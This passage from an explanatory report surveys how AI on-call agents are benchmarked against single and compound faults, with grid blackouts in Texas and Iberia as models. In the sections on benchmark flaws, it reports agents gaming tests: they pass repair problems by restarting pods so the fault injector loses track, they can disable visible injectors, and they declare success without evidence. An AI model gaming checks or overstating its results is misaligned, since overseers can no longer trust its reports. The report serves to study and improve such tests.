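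Temperature is only one of the shared causes. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants* allows for fuel shortages as well as weather, and it found strong evidence in records from Texas and the western United States that plants using the same fuel tend to fail together. A model that includes only temperature would treat the failures of two gas plants as independent at a given temperature, even if both plants drew from the same pipeline.

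Power from neighbouring regions was also a shared resource. SPP and MISO, the grid operator to SPP's east, together imported nearly 13,000 MW from areas where the weather was milder. Larger connections would have helped Texas, but FERC and NERC point out that this would probably have left less power for SPP and MISO.

### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal had a different problem, which was high voltage. Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits as well as frequency. They control voltage partly through reactive power, the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines tend to push the voltage up. A power plant can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, but if that plant disconnects, the voltage rises. High voltage can damage equipment, so plants have protective devices that disconnect them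 when it gets too high.

A simplified example shows the danger. Ten plants have protective devices set at 435 kilovolts (kV), 436 kV and so on up to 444 kV, and each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 2 kV. The grid is stable at 434 kV. A small disturbance then takes it to 435 kV:

- The first plant disconnects, and the voltage rises to 437 kV.
- The next two disconnect, which takes it to 441 kV.
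- Four more disconnect, which takes it to 449 kV, above the settings of the last three.

All ten protective devices have worked as their owners set them, and the grid has lost every plant. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, the voltage would stop rising at 435.5 kV and the other nine plants would keep running. Testing each device separately would give the same results in both cases.

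ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the final report that a panel of 49 experts published in March 2026 for the association of European grid operators. The panel attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid drops in output, and plant disconnections. Together these made the voltage rise quickly and set off a cascade of further disconnections in Spain. This was the first blackout in the continental European grid in which plants disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

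The first generators disconnected at 12:32, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and the cascade took about 90 seconds. Both countries lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Some of the devices that disconnected were on small solar installations. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says manufacturers' data showed that many inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, shut down because of high voltage. Each inverter responds to the voltage at its own connection, so it can shut down even while the voltage on the main transmission lines is within its limits, and a shutdown that is correct for the inverter may still harm the grid.

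### The dispute over responsibility

The dispute over who was responsible includes whether the larger plants' protections all worked correctly. According to the Spanish government's June 2025 report, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too little voltage control, and some conventional plants had not provided the control they were supposed to. Red Eléctrica defended its planning and said that some plants had disconnected too early. The large power companies blamed Red Eléctrica's management of the grid.

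The panel's findings include both weak voltage control and the disconnections, so they do not fully vindicate either side. Its leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators unaffected by the blackout, although Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart also had members on the panel. Its task was to find technical causes and recommend improvements, not to decide who should pay.

A second argument is about Spain's energy policy. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the outage raised doubts about the country's heavy use of renewable power and its plan to close nuclear plants. The government and some experts denied that these policies had exposed the grid to a blackout. Digital Substation interprets the final report as describing a failure of voltage management, not of any technology. ENTSO-E says its recommended solutions are already available,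 which is evidence that a grid with a lot of solar power can control its voltage. But critics can reasonably reply that Spain expanded solar power before putting those solutions in place.

### Two models for a test

A tester who wants a scenario like Texas should start with the shared condition and let it determine the faults. Switching off ten plants at random would miss most of what made the event difficult. In a simulated grid, the tester can lower the temperature, which makes plants more likely to fail, slows repairs, reduces the gas supply and raises demand. In a cloud service, the tester could introduce a shared clock fault that makes some log-ins fail and puts some records in the wrong order. The symptoms would look unrelated, and an agent that repaired them one at a time would keep finding more.

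A scenario like the Iberian one can start with very little broken. The tester gives each safeguard a setting that makes sense by itself, adds a small disturbance and checks whether the safeguards trigger one another. Something similar happened with Amazon's load balancers in October 2025, when repeated health checks took working machines out of service. The tester should also include versions in which the settings are far enough apart for the system to recover, because otherwise an agent could pass by always predicting a collapse.

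The time available also changes what a test can measure. In Texas, 31 minutes passed between the first order to disconnect customers and the start of the nine-minute timers, so an agent could have advised on which circuits to spare. The ninety seconds in Iberia would have been too short for an agent to investigate, propose a remedy and wait for a person to approve it. A fair Iberian scenario would begin earlier, while operators could still start another plant or change how existing plants controlled the voltage.

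A real grid can have features of both models. In Texas, protective devices could have caused the grid to collapse once their timers ran out. FERC and NERC also warn that if the grid had begun automatically disconnecting customers that night, voltage might have risen too high in some areas and caused more plants to fail. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines, which can raise voltage. An agent that had learned from Texas to disconnect customers whenever plants fail could therefore have made the voltage problem in Spain worse. A tester can check for this by pairing two scenarios that both begin with several plants disconnecting, one with low frequency and the other with high voltage.

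## The first agent tests: one fault at a time, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, before the Texas crisis, the French grid operator RTE ran a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants trained AI agents to keep a simulated grid running. Every five simulated minutes, an agent could change the connections inside substations to reroute power, or adjust the output of generators. In the competition's robustness track, an opponent program disconnected a line from time to time, which pushed more power onto the other lines. A line that stayed overloaded for too long also disconnected, so a poor response to one lost line could start a cascade and end the run in a blackout.

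The opponent attacked only one line at a time, much as under the N-1 rule. The agent also received full readings from the grid, including which lines were out, so it had to respond to each fault but did not have to find it. Later tests on cloud services made finding the fault a large part of the work, but most still used a single fault.

### A live service with one thing wrong

Two sets of tests from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, established the usual method, which is to inject a fault into a small working service. Both run their services on Kubernetes, software that starts programs, replaces them if they crash and connects them to one another. It runs each copy of a program in a unit called a pod.

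One AIOpsLab problem closely resembles the SREGym problem in which a social network has a wrong port. In the AIOpsLab problem, the port belongs to the program that handles mentions of other users, and an error message shows that uploading user mentions failed. AIOpsLab sets four kinds of task: detecting a fault, locating the faulty component, explaining the cause and repairing the service.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared AIOpsLab's own agent with Stratus, a new agent that can undo its changes and try again. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

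| Task | Problems | AIOpsLab's agent | Stratus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 32 | 62.5% | 90.6% |
| Locate | 28 | 46.9% | 51.2% |
| Explain the cause | 26 | 38.5% | 34.6% |
| Repair | 13 | 46.2% | 69.2% |

Scoring the tasks separately shows which stage is weakest. But Clark and colleagues object that in a real incident, early evidence and actions affect later decisions. Separate scores cannot show whether a wrong diagnosis would have led the agent to a harmful repair.

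*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), developed at IBM, began with 102 scenarios covering broken services, security compliance and cloud spending. Agents using the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of the broken-service scenarios. These early scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date.

### Breaking the agent's own tools

An agent's tools can fail too. During the London power failure, the controllers blocked a remote command from the staff. An agent sending that command might get an error message or no reply at all. A second line of research makes the agent's tools fail while keeping its task the same. The tasks are mostly everyday office work and shopping.

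Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) includes eight faults: timeouts, dropped connections, temporary and permanent limits on requests, and replies that are incomplete, empty, out of date or in an unexpected format. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in 1,280 runs across 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. The faults lowered reliability by 7.5% for a simple agent design and by 10% for one that reflects on its mistakes. The simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, but with so few faults the difference could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions had a similar effect, lowering Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

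The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (October 2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. They used six types of fault: a small mistake in the reply, a wrong answer, an invalid format, an explicit error, a delay and no reply. Each fault could be permanent, happen once or come and go. They tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, with 1,350 runs in total. With faults, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its score than the smaller one.

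This 60% drop partly reflects the choice of faults. About 91% were permanent, and the most common was a tool that returned an error every time. If no other tool could do the job, even a perfect agent would have failed. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile, because people are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones. To measure an agent's skill, a tester would also have to check that the task was still possible, as the NRC does for critical tasks.

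AgentChaos (August 2026) alters the replies an agent receives from its own language model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that these alterations reduced the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points, though the typical drop may be much smaller.

A missing reply is more dangerous when the tool changes something, because the agent does not know whether the change went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and repeated requests into the software that carries out an agent's actions. Three simple versions of that software each performed an action more than once in 117 of 200 trials. A version that kept a lasting record of each action and checked what had happened never repeated an action. Xu replayed recorded model outputs, so the results concern the software and not the models' decisions.

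### Do these tests combine faults?

Several faults can occur in one ReliabilityBench run, but only by chance. For each tool call, the test makes a new random draw and injects at most one fault. If each call has a 20% chance of a fault, a task with five calls will have two or more faults in about 26% of runs (1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). These faults come one after another and have no shared cause. In the MCP study, a permanent fault also affects later calls, but it is still a single fault. In a real outage, one broken network link could disable an agent's metrics, logs and restart command together.

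*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a shared cause. It covers more than 29,000 runs by teams of agents and disrupts the messages between them, for example by dropping messages or removing part of their content. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, mainly because the agents could often get the missing evidence by another route. Teams organised as a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. A mechanism for recovering lost evidence worked if one route was intact but failed when the same fault reached every route, a weakness shared by the duplicated cables at Browns Ferry. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, rising to about three quarters when part of a message was missing.

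### The case for a single fault

The strongest argument for single-fault tests is that they let testers learn why an agent failed. The tester knows exactly what is wrong and can inject the same fault again after changing one thing about the agent. If the result changes consistently, the change to the agent is the likely reason.

Chen and colleagues used AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems in this way. Stratus solved nine of them. It solved only two when the researchers prevented it from retrying after a failed repair, and three when they let it retry without first undoing the failed repair. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it is plausible because the failed repairs often left the service in a worse state. In effect, the agent had added a second fault, so the researchers learned something about compound failures from a single-fault test.

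Woo and colleagues controlled their comparisons even more tightly by replaying the same failed tool call and changing only how the model received the error. When a temporary error appeared in its usual place, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. Additional faults would have made this weakness harder to isolate.

Simple tests also make it easier to study an agent's mistakes. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors in 310 recorded ITBench runs. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash contained 2.6 kinds of error on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Across the models, the strongest predictor of failure was declaring success without good evidence. This finding suggests a specific improvement that a success rate alone would not reveal.

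Cost is a weaker argument for testing one fault at a time. Stratus with GPT-4o took about 29 minutes and $6.11 for each of ITBench's 18 repair problems. Those problems form 153 pairs. If each pair took the same time and money as a single problem, running them all once would take about 73 hours and cost $935, which a company could easily afford. But someone would also have to check that each pair broke the service as intended and that an agent could still repair it.

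An agent's diagnosis can be hard to grade even when there is only one fault. Some tests require the diagnosis to match a fixed label exactly, and Clark and colleagues found that agents often gave correct diagnoses that these tests marked wrong.

### Injecting faults and injecting symptoms

Clark and colleagues also argue that several agent tests misuse chaos engineering tools. Tools such as Chaos Mesh stop programs, drop network packets or slow processors to test whether a service copes. This produces symptoms, but there may be no underlying defect for an agent to find.

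An online shop might fail to take orders because a port number is wrong, which an agent can find and correct. Orders might also fail because a chaos tool is dropping the packets that carry them. In that case every setting in the shop is correct, and the only way to repair the fault is to switch off the tool, which doesn't show whether the agent could handle a real outage. Clark and colleagues count 6 scenarios with this problem among ITBench's 36 scenarios about broken services. Another benchmark, MicroRemed, takes all its faults from a chaos tool called Chaos Mesh.

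AIOpsLab and ITBench also run their fault injectors as identifiable pods inside the system the agent inspects. An agent can find an injector and disable it without learning anything about the fault. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent.

The distinction between faults and symptoms is useful, but injecting a symptom is sometimes reasonable. Engineers often have to work around problems whose cause they cannot reach, perhaps by moving traffic elsewhere when a cable is cut outside the building. A test that drops packets could measure this skill fairly if the service had another route and the grader accepted its use. SREGym's own fault injectors include tools that stop programs and put stress on hardware.

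### Passing by restarting everything

A more serious problem appeared in the results for Stratus. Chen and colleagues noticed that their agent passed 8 ITBench problems by restarting the failing pods one by one. Each restart created a new pod that the fault injector did not recognise, so the fault disappeared, the alert cleared, and ITBench counted the problem as solved. Clark and colleagues conclude that a simple pod-restarting loop could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems without diagnosing anything.

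With GPT-4o, Stratus solved nine of the 18 problems, or 50%, while ITBench's own agent scored 9.2%. If those nine included the eight restart cases, Stratus repaired only one problem without a restart, and most of its lead may have come from a flaw in the test.

Restarting is often sensible. It can fix a program that has run out of memory, and engineers often restore a service before they know the cause. But a wrong setting or a damaged disk would normally still be there after the restart. A test in which restarting removes such faults rewards agents for a habit that will fail on real ones.

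Sebin and colleagues, who include some of ITBench's makers, recommend that agents provide evidence of success before they stop, such as a cleared alert or a healthy reading. This would help with overconfident agents, but the restart loop also clears the alert. The evidence also has to show that the service works and that the fault has been fixed rather than hidden.

### How the benchmarks changed

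Some critics of these benchmarks also helped make them. Yinfang Chen, the lead author of AIOpsLab, co-wrote SREGym and the Stratus paper, and Saurabh Jha, the lead author of ITBench, also co-wrote the Stratus paper. SREGym includes 34 problems from the two older benchmarks, and its graders check the state of the running service instead of relying on alerts.

IBM also worked with Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, on *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version that uses 59 recorded incidents instead of a live service. The agent searches the saved alerts, logs and traces and lists the components it identifies as causes of the failure. If it misses a true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed components that are true causes, so an agent that lists the one true cause and one wrong component scores 0.5. At launch in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7,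 scored 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%. These scores are not comparable with the 11.4% from 2025 because the task and scoring are different.

Agents cannot restart a service in a recording, so the restart loop no longer works, but the test no longer measures repair either. Clark and colleagues object to recordings in general because the agent cannot try something and see how the service responds. The chaos tools also still affect the results, because they caused some of the recorded incidents. An agent that correctly traces a failure to the tool's controller loses marks for naming it, under a rule that stops agents from getting credit for finding the test equipment.

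Other tests keep the live service and make restarts less useful as a shortcut. Tian and colleagues log each restart and count it towards a score for risky interventions. *Incident-Arena* (2026) compares ten benchmarks, including on whether a repair has to last. One of them, InfraBench, keeps checking the service under load after the repair and checks it again after a restart. SREGym keeps its simulated users active during its check, but *Incident-Arena* found no stated period for which the repair must last.

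*Incident-Arena* also considers whether test makers require two trial runs for each problem, one with a known correct repair, which must pass, and one where the agent does nothing, which must fail. The do-nothing run would not have exposed the flaw in ITBench, where faults disappeared only after a restart. Test makers should therefore also run a script that restarts every pod. If it passes, they should check carefully whether a restart would really have fixed that fault.

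## Agent benchmarks with several faults, 2026

SREGym closed off several of the shortcuts in earlier agent tests and added a few compound problems. ORCA-Bench has more than a thousand diagnosis tasks, some with overlapping faults. PowerAgentBench-SS tests whether agents can find the pairs of line failures that would do the most damage to a power grid. Agents scored poorly on the hard parts of all three benchmarks, but it is hard to tell how much combining faults lowered their scores.

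### Compound problems in SREGym

Of SREGym's 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 use similar faults in other applications or components. The remaining 13 use faults or failure modes that the older benchmarks lack, such as failing disks and metastable overloads.

Testers can also switch on noise, which a good agent ignores. Noise means brief disturbances that clear up without help, such as a program that crashes and restarts. In the published runs, two kinds began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each.

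Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairings of a fault with a component. Choosing any two gives up to 6.6 million double faults. A tester can create one by running two fault injectors, but checking that the result is a fair problem takes longer.

In the concurrent problem, set in the small social network, a wrong setting stops Kubernetes from placing the tracing program on any machine, and a wrong port breaks the program that handles user IDs. Clark and colleagues want the agent to repair the port first, because customers notice only that fault. However, the repair grader checks the service only after the agent finishes, so the order of repairs does not affect the score. The missing traces could also make the port fault harder to find, even though the two faults have separate causes.

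In the correlated problems, the agent has to connect symptoms that share a cause. One such problem involves a faulty image, the packaged file Kubernetes uses to start a program.

### The retry storm, step by step

SREGym has three metastable problems. One uses a hotel-booking service whose programs send requests to one another. The testers set each request to time out after 50 milliseconds and to be retried up to 30 times. They raise the load to 3,000 requests a second, which leaves the service vulnerable but still working, and then briefly stress the processors.

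During the stress, replies take longer than 50 milliseconds, so the programs give up and try again. A request that never gets an answer in time produces 31 attempts in about 1.55 seconds, ignoring any pauses between them. If this happens to every request, the service receives

3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second.

As in the online shop's retry storm, the queue is by then so long that the overload outlasts the stress.

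For example, if the service can handle 4,000 attempts a second when healthy, it could recover without help only once customers sent fewer than about 129 requests a second (4,000 / 31).

A restart clears the waiting attempts, but if the agent doesn't change the timeout and retry settings, the next short slowdown can start another retry storm.

Each metastable problem combines a wrong setting in the application with a limit on processor time or memory. The setting shows up in traces and configuration files. The limit causes no error messages, and an agent finds it only by checking the service's resource allocation.

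The agents usually found the setting, but none identified both parts of the fault and how they interacted. In one run, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found the limit and then dismissed the setting as a side effect. Some agents repaired the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs. Clark and colleagues say a full repair also removes the limit, but the successful runs suggest that this was not always necessary, at least at the load tested.

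Another metastable problem makes programs clean up their memory far too often. In one failed run, the agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, although the second program did its work in microseconds. The agent concluded that someone had added 150 milliseconds of artificial network delay in each direction, but nobody had. Restarting the programs would have broken the loop that kept the problem going, but the agent never did this. Its guess was plausible in a test, because testers often add network delay this way.

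### How SREGym grades an agent

An AI model marks the written diagnosis using a description of the true fault and a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what kind it is and how far its effects reach. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass, so one that gets the kind of fault completely wrong fails because it can get no more than six.

This rule is less strict about a diagnosis that misses one of two faults. The diagnosis should fail the question about whether it names every component involved, but a lenient grader could still answer yes to the other eight questions.

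To check the grader, an expert co-author of the paper independently marked 100 diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official grader, agreed with the expert on 95 of them, Kimi K2.5 on 88, and GPT-5.4 on 85. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other on 97. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of model.

The same figures also show that the models made mostly the same mistakes. Each verdict is a pass or a fail, so two graders differ only when exactly one of them disagrees with the expert. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi on 12, but the two models differed on only three, so all 12 of Kimi's disagreements must be among GPT-5.4's 15. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about two (100 × 0.15 × 0.12). Checking GPT-5.4's grading against Kimi's would have caught only three of the 15 errors.

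Sonnet 4.6's grades were closer to the expert's, but it also graded agents that ran on Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues found that models often overrate others from their own company, so its scores for those agents may be too high.

The program that grades the repair checks that the fault is gone, that customers' requests succeed, and that the application and the cluster are healthy. For metastable problems, it keeps checking whether the failure returns.

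### Scores on ported and new problems

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for on-call work, with two models. They also tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it. The table shows how the scores without noise changed from the 34 ported problems to the 13 with new kinds of failure.

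| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% → 33.3% | 83.3% → 59.0% | 63.7% → 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% → 38.5% | 71.6% → 74.4% | 60.8% → 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% → 25.6% | 66.7% → 41.0% | 57.8% → 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 42.2% → 15.4% | 46.1% → 12.8% | 27.5% → 10.3% |

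The November revision of the paper left these results unchanged but corrected some of the overall figures. The May version gave Stratus with Kimi a repair rate of 60.6% across all 90 problems, which was inconsistent with its breakdown by problem type. The revision gives 40.4%, which is consistent with the breakdown.

Claude Code repaired the new problems about as often as the old ones, so its drop came entirely from fewer correct diagnoses. The percentages correspond to 15 correct diagnoses and 29 successful repairs in its 39 runs on the new problems, with both in 11 runs. It repaired the service in 11 of the 15 runs with a correct diagnosis (73%) and in 18 of the 24 without one (75%).

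Stratus with Sonnet followed much the same pattern, succeeding at repair in 7 of the 13 runs it diagnosed correctly and 16 of the other 26. Over all 90 problems, however, every agent had a much higher repair rate when its diagnosis was correct.

This has at least two possible explanations. An agent may repair some of the new failures by restarting a program or undoing a suspicious setting, without knowing the cause. Restarts were the most common kind of change that Claude Code and Codex made. An agent may also learn more about the failure after submitting its diagnosis, from repairs that don't work. Stratus with Sonnet needed an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

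### Did combining faults cause the drop?

The 13 new problems mix compound failures with unfamiliar single faults, so the headline result does not by itself show that agents that can handle single failures are unable to handle compound ones.

One of the single faults is a damaged disk that returns occasional read errors and crashes the databases that use it. In nine runs by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis was correct on more than two of the nine questions. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and none mentioned that the hardware might be defective. This is a serious weakness, but it is unrelated to combining faults.

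The May version of the paper also lists all the problems in order of average success, apparently from highest to lowest. The names and descriptions identify six of them as compound:

- The two correlated problems did well. The faulty image is at the very top of the list, and the other is in the top third.
- The concurrent problem is near the middle, with other wrong-port problems both above and below it.
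- All three metastable problems are in the bottom third.

A shared cause does not seem to have made the problems harder, and it may have made them easier, since one faulty image can produce several clues that point to the same cause. If the correlated problems are among the 13, they raised the group's average. The metastable problems were hard, but so were many single faults. The last three problems on the list all involve the same simple mistake, a wrong label that determines which pods receive a service's traffic. They rank below the damaged disk problem, which suggests that almost no run solved them. When every agent fails on such an ordinary fault, testers should also check the problem and its grader.

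Success rates would drop somewhat even if every problem in the group had only two faults. Claude Code solved 60.8% of the ported problems, so it would solve about 37% of pairs (0.608²) if its chances of solving each problem were independent. Its actual rate of 28.2% is not far below that baseline. Codex and Stratus with Sonnet fell further below their baselines of 33% and 41%.

Unfamiliarity with the test is a less likely explanation. The 43 problems with similar faults were also new, and Claude Code solved 70.5% of them, a higher share than it solved of the ported problems. Agents that had only memorised the older benchmarks should have done worse on the new problems.

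The small sample is another limitation. Each score on the new problems covers 39 runs, three for each of 13 problems, and runs of the same problem tend to have the same result. If each problem is counted only once, the drop is still too large to attribute to chance for Stratus with Sonnet and Codex, but it is borderline for Claude Code.

With noise switched on, Claude Code solved 48.7% of the new problems, or 19 runs compared with 11 without noise. This improvement is surprising because noise is a distraction. If noise made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, assuming the runs are independent. Claude Code also solved 52.0% of the ported problems under noise, so its drop from ported to new problems almost disappeared in those runs.

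These results support the narrower claim that the agents of early 2026 were much worse at diagnosing some unfamiliar failures, including hardware faults and metastable overloads. To measure the effect of compounding, a tester would have to compare how agents handle the same faults alone and together.

### Settling on the first anomaly

The records of the agents' actions are more informative about compound failures than the scores. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and stop looking.

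One problem removes the setting that specifies where an online shop's front page sends requests about customers' carts. Stratus noticed that a different program had a low memory limit and raised it, but left the real fault in place. Claude Code concentrated on the tracing system. Neither agent looked at the front page's settings in any run. In the paper's step-by-step example, Codex followed the failing cart requests to the front page and restored the missing setting.

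Agents sometimes saw the right evidence and explained it away. In another problem, a wrong database password makes a program crash. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the program could reach the database over the network but not open a working connection, which fits a bad password much better. In one run, the agent brought up the password command several times and still blamed memory.

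Noise makes this habit more harmful because it gives agents more anomalies to settle on. Across all 90 problems, noise lowered every agent's diagnosis score, and Codex's fell from 70.0% to 59.3%. Large systems probably have the same effect. SREGym's largest application has 40 small programs, while big companies run thousands, a few of which nearly always have minor faults.

With concurrent faults, the first anomaly an agent finds may well be a real fault. Repairing it will bring some improvement, which makes stopping seem reasonable even though the other fault remains. Similarly, in the metastable problems, the misconfigured setting explained enough of the trouble that agents that found it did not look for the limit.

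Clark and colleagues contrast this with a human engineer, who would consider several explanations at once, but they did not test any people. People also settle on explanations too early. The operators at Three Mile Island wrongly believed for more than two hours that the relief valve was closed. A fair comparison would give engineers the same problems, tools and 30-minute limit.

The habit may also be fading. Rachleff and others at Cognition, which sells an on-call agent, write in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (2026) that until the past year agents were too quick to declare that they had found the answer and did not explore broadly enough. Cognition has a commercial reason to say that agents have improved, but its description of the earlier ones matches what Clark and colleagues saw.

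### Overlapping faults and vague reports

*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) tests diagnosis on a much larger scale. Traversal, which sells AI tools for diagnosing outages, developed the benchmark with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. It uses an online shop made up of 19 small programs in 13 programming languages. The shop produced more than 50 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces over six days. Agents can also read its source code.

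Some of the 1,079 tasks have a single fault, some a cascade, and some several overlapping faults. The agent may learn of the problem within minutes or many hours later. The initial report may name the failing service or say only that users are having problems with the site. Some tasks are controls with no fault, where the correct answer is that there is no incident. These would catch an agent that always reports a fault.

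The best of the five models tested identified every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with only a vague report, the best score was 10%. Agents often named the most visible symptom instead of the fault that caused it, especially when several programs separated the two. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations.

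Requiring agents to find every root cause makes sense when faults overlap, because one missed fault can keep the service down. But the rule lowers scores on those tasks even if the overlap itself adds no difficulty. The 25.3% figure combines different kinds of task, so readers cannot tell from it whether overlap made each fault harder to find. Removing the source code lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, so access to information clearly mattered.

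Traversal benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate, and Gong and colleagues argue that companies will need purpose-built systems as well as better models to solve the problem. The results are still worth taking seriously because experienced engineers checked every reference answer, the automatic scoring agreed closely with human judges, and the tasks are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

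### The worst pairs of broken power lines

Grid operators have dealt with combinations of faults for much longer, and they can calculate the effects of each combination. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses these calculations to test whether agents search well. "SS" stands for "steady state", because the test examines power flows after they have settled following line outages, not in the seconds before.

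The test uses a standard grid with 39 connection points and 46 branches (lines and similar links). Any two branches can be out together, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The overloads that each pair of outages causes in the rest of the grid are calculated in advance, but the agent cannot see the results. It may check 80 pairs with an exact calculation and then submit the 20 it considers worst. Mylonas and colleagues used eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

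The main score is evidence-backed recall:

(pairs in the true worst 20 that the agent both checked and submitted) / 20.

Suppose an agent's 80 checks include ten of the true worst 20 pairs, but it submits only six of those. It also submits four others from the worst 20 that it guessed without checking. Ten of its answers are correct, but its evidence-backed recall is 6/20, or 0.30. Counting only checked pairs is a good rule when another engineer must be able to verify the answer.

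The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, which measures how many dangerous pairs an agent misses. It counts the worst 5%, or 52 pairs, as dangerous:

(dangerous pairs that the agent did not both check and submit) / 52.

The name "false-safe rate" is a little misleading, because an agent can submit only 20 pairs. Even a perfect answer leaves out 32 of the 52 dangerous pairs and has a false-safe rate of 62%, which doesn't mean the agent declared those pairs safe. The rate can still be used to rank agents, but Mylonas and colleagues do not report it for the agents they tested.

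| Method | Average evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|
| Check the pairs that carry the most power | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.081 |
| Random choice | 0.079 |
| Command-R-35B | 0.019 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.013 |

The simple loading rule found about ten of the worst 20 pairs, and GPT-5.5 found six. The rule works because when a heavily loaded line is lost, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them. GPT-5.5's results also varied much more between versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 0.214 compared with 0.024 for the rule.

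The loading rule was one of the tools the agents could use. An agent could have matched its result by requesting its ranking, checking the first 80 pairs and submitting the worst 20. Qwen3.5's results were identical to those of a different ranking tool, which estimates how power will shift after an outage. That tool did no better than chance at finding the worst 20 on this grid, though its method sounds more sophisticated. An agent could have discovered this by checking ten pairs from each ranking, then continued with the more productive one.

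The other two models had trouble with the procedure. Mistral-Nemo checked only 28 pairs on average. Command-R found some severe pairs but formally submitted its answer in only one of the eight versions.

None of the language models attempted a repair, although they had a tool for changing the output of power plants. This is weak evidence that they couldn't make one, because the task treated repair as optional. A scripted method that used the tool reduced the overloads by only 7.7%.

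PowerAgentBench-SS tests combinations of faults, but not correlated ones. It lists every pair of lines once, whether or not they share a pylon, and doesn't account for how likely each pair is to fail together. Two lines on the same pylons may fail together far more often than two unrelated lines, so a grid operator would usually worry more about them, even if losing them caused somewhat less damage.

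The calculation also leaves out voltage and reactive power, so the test could not reproduce the cascade in Spain and Portugal. Mylonas and colleagues describe the test as a pilot and suggest adding more realistic physics and larger grids.

### Newer models and later scores

AI companies have released several stronger models since these tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026) compares SWE-2.1 with GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon. The scores for Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.5 therefore show what agents could do earlier in 2026.

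At least one later agent has done much better on a smaller version of SREGym. In October, Rachleff and colleagues reported that Devin Oncall, Cognition's own product, diagnosed and repaired every problem in SREGym-Lite. The smaller set has 21 faults, compared with 90 problems in the full version, so the result cannot be compared directly with the earlier scores. But SREGym-Lite is of little use for ranking the best agents if one can already get a perfect score.

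*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler system, with no language-model agent, that also did well on SREGym-Lite. An ordinary program collects evidence from the cluster and lists possible causes, and a model called Jev chooses among them. The system passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%) and typically took about 15 seconds, but it does not attempt repairs. Its success suggests that a fixed procedure can expose the cause of many of these faults. A high diagnosis score on SREGym-Lite may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would cope when the cause is an interaction that nobody has put on the list.

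## Building a scenario from a real outage: Microsoft 365, November 2026

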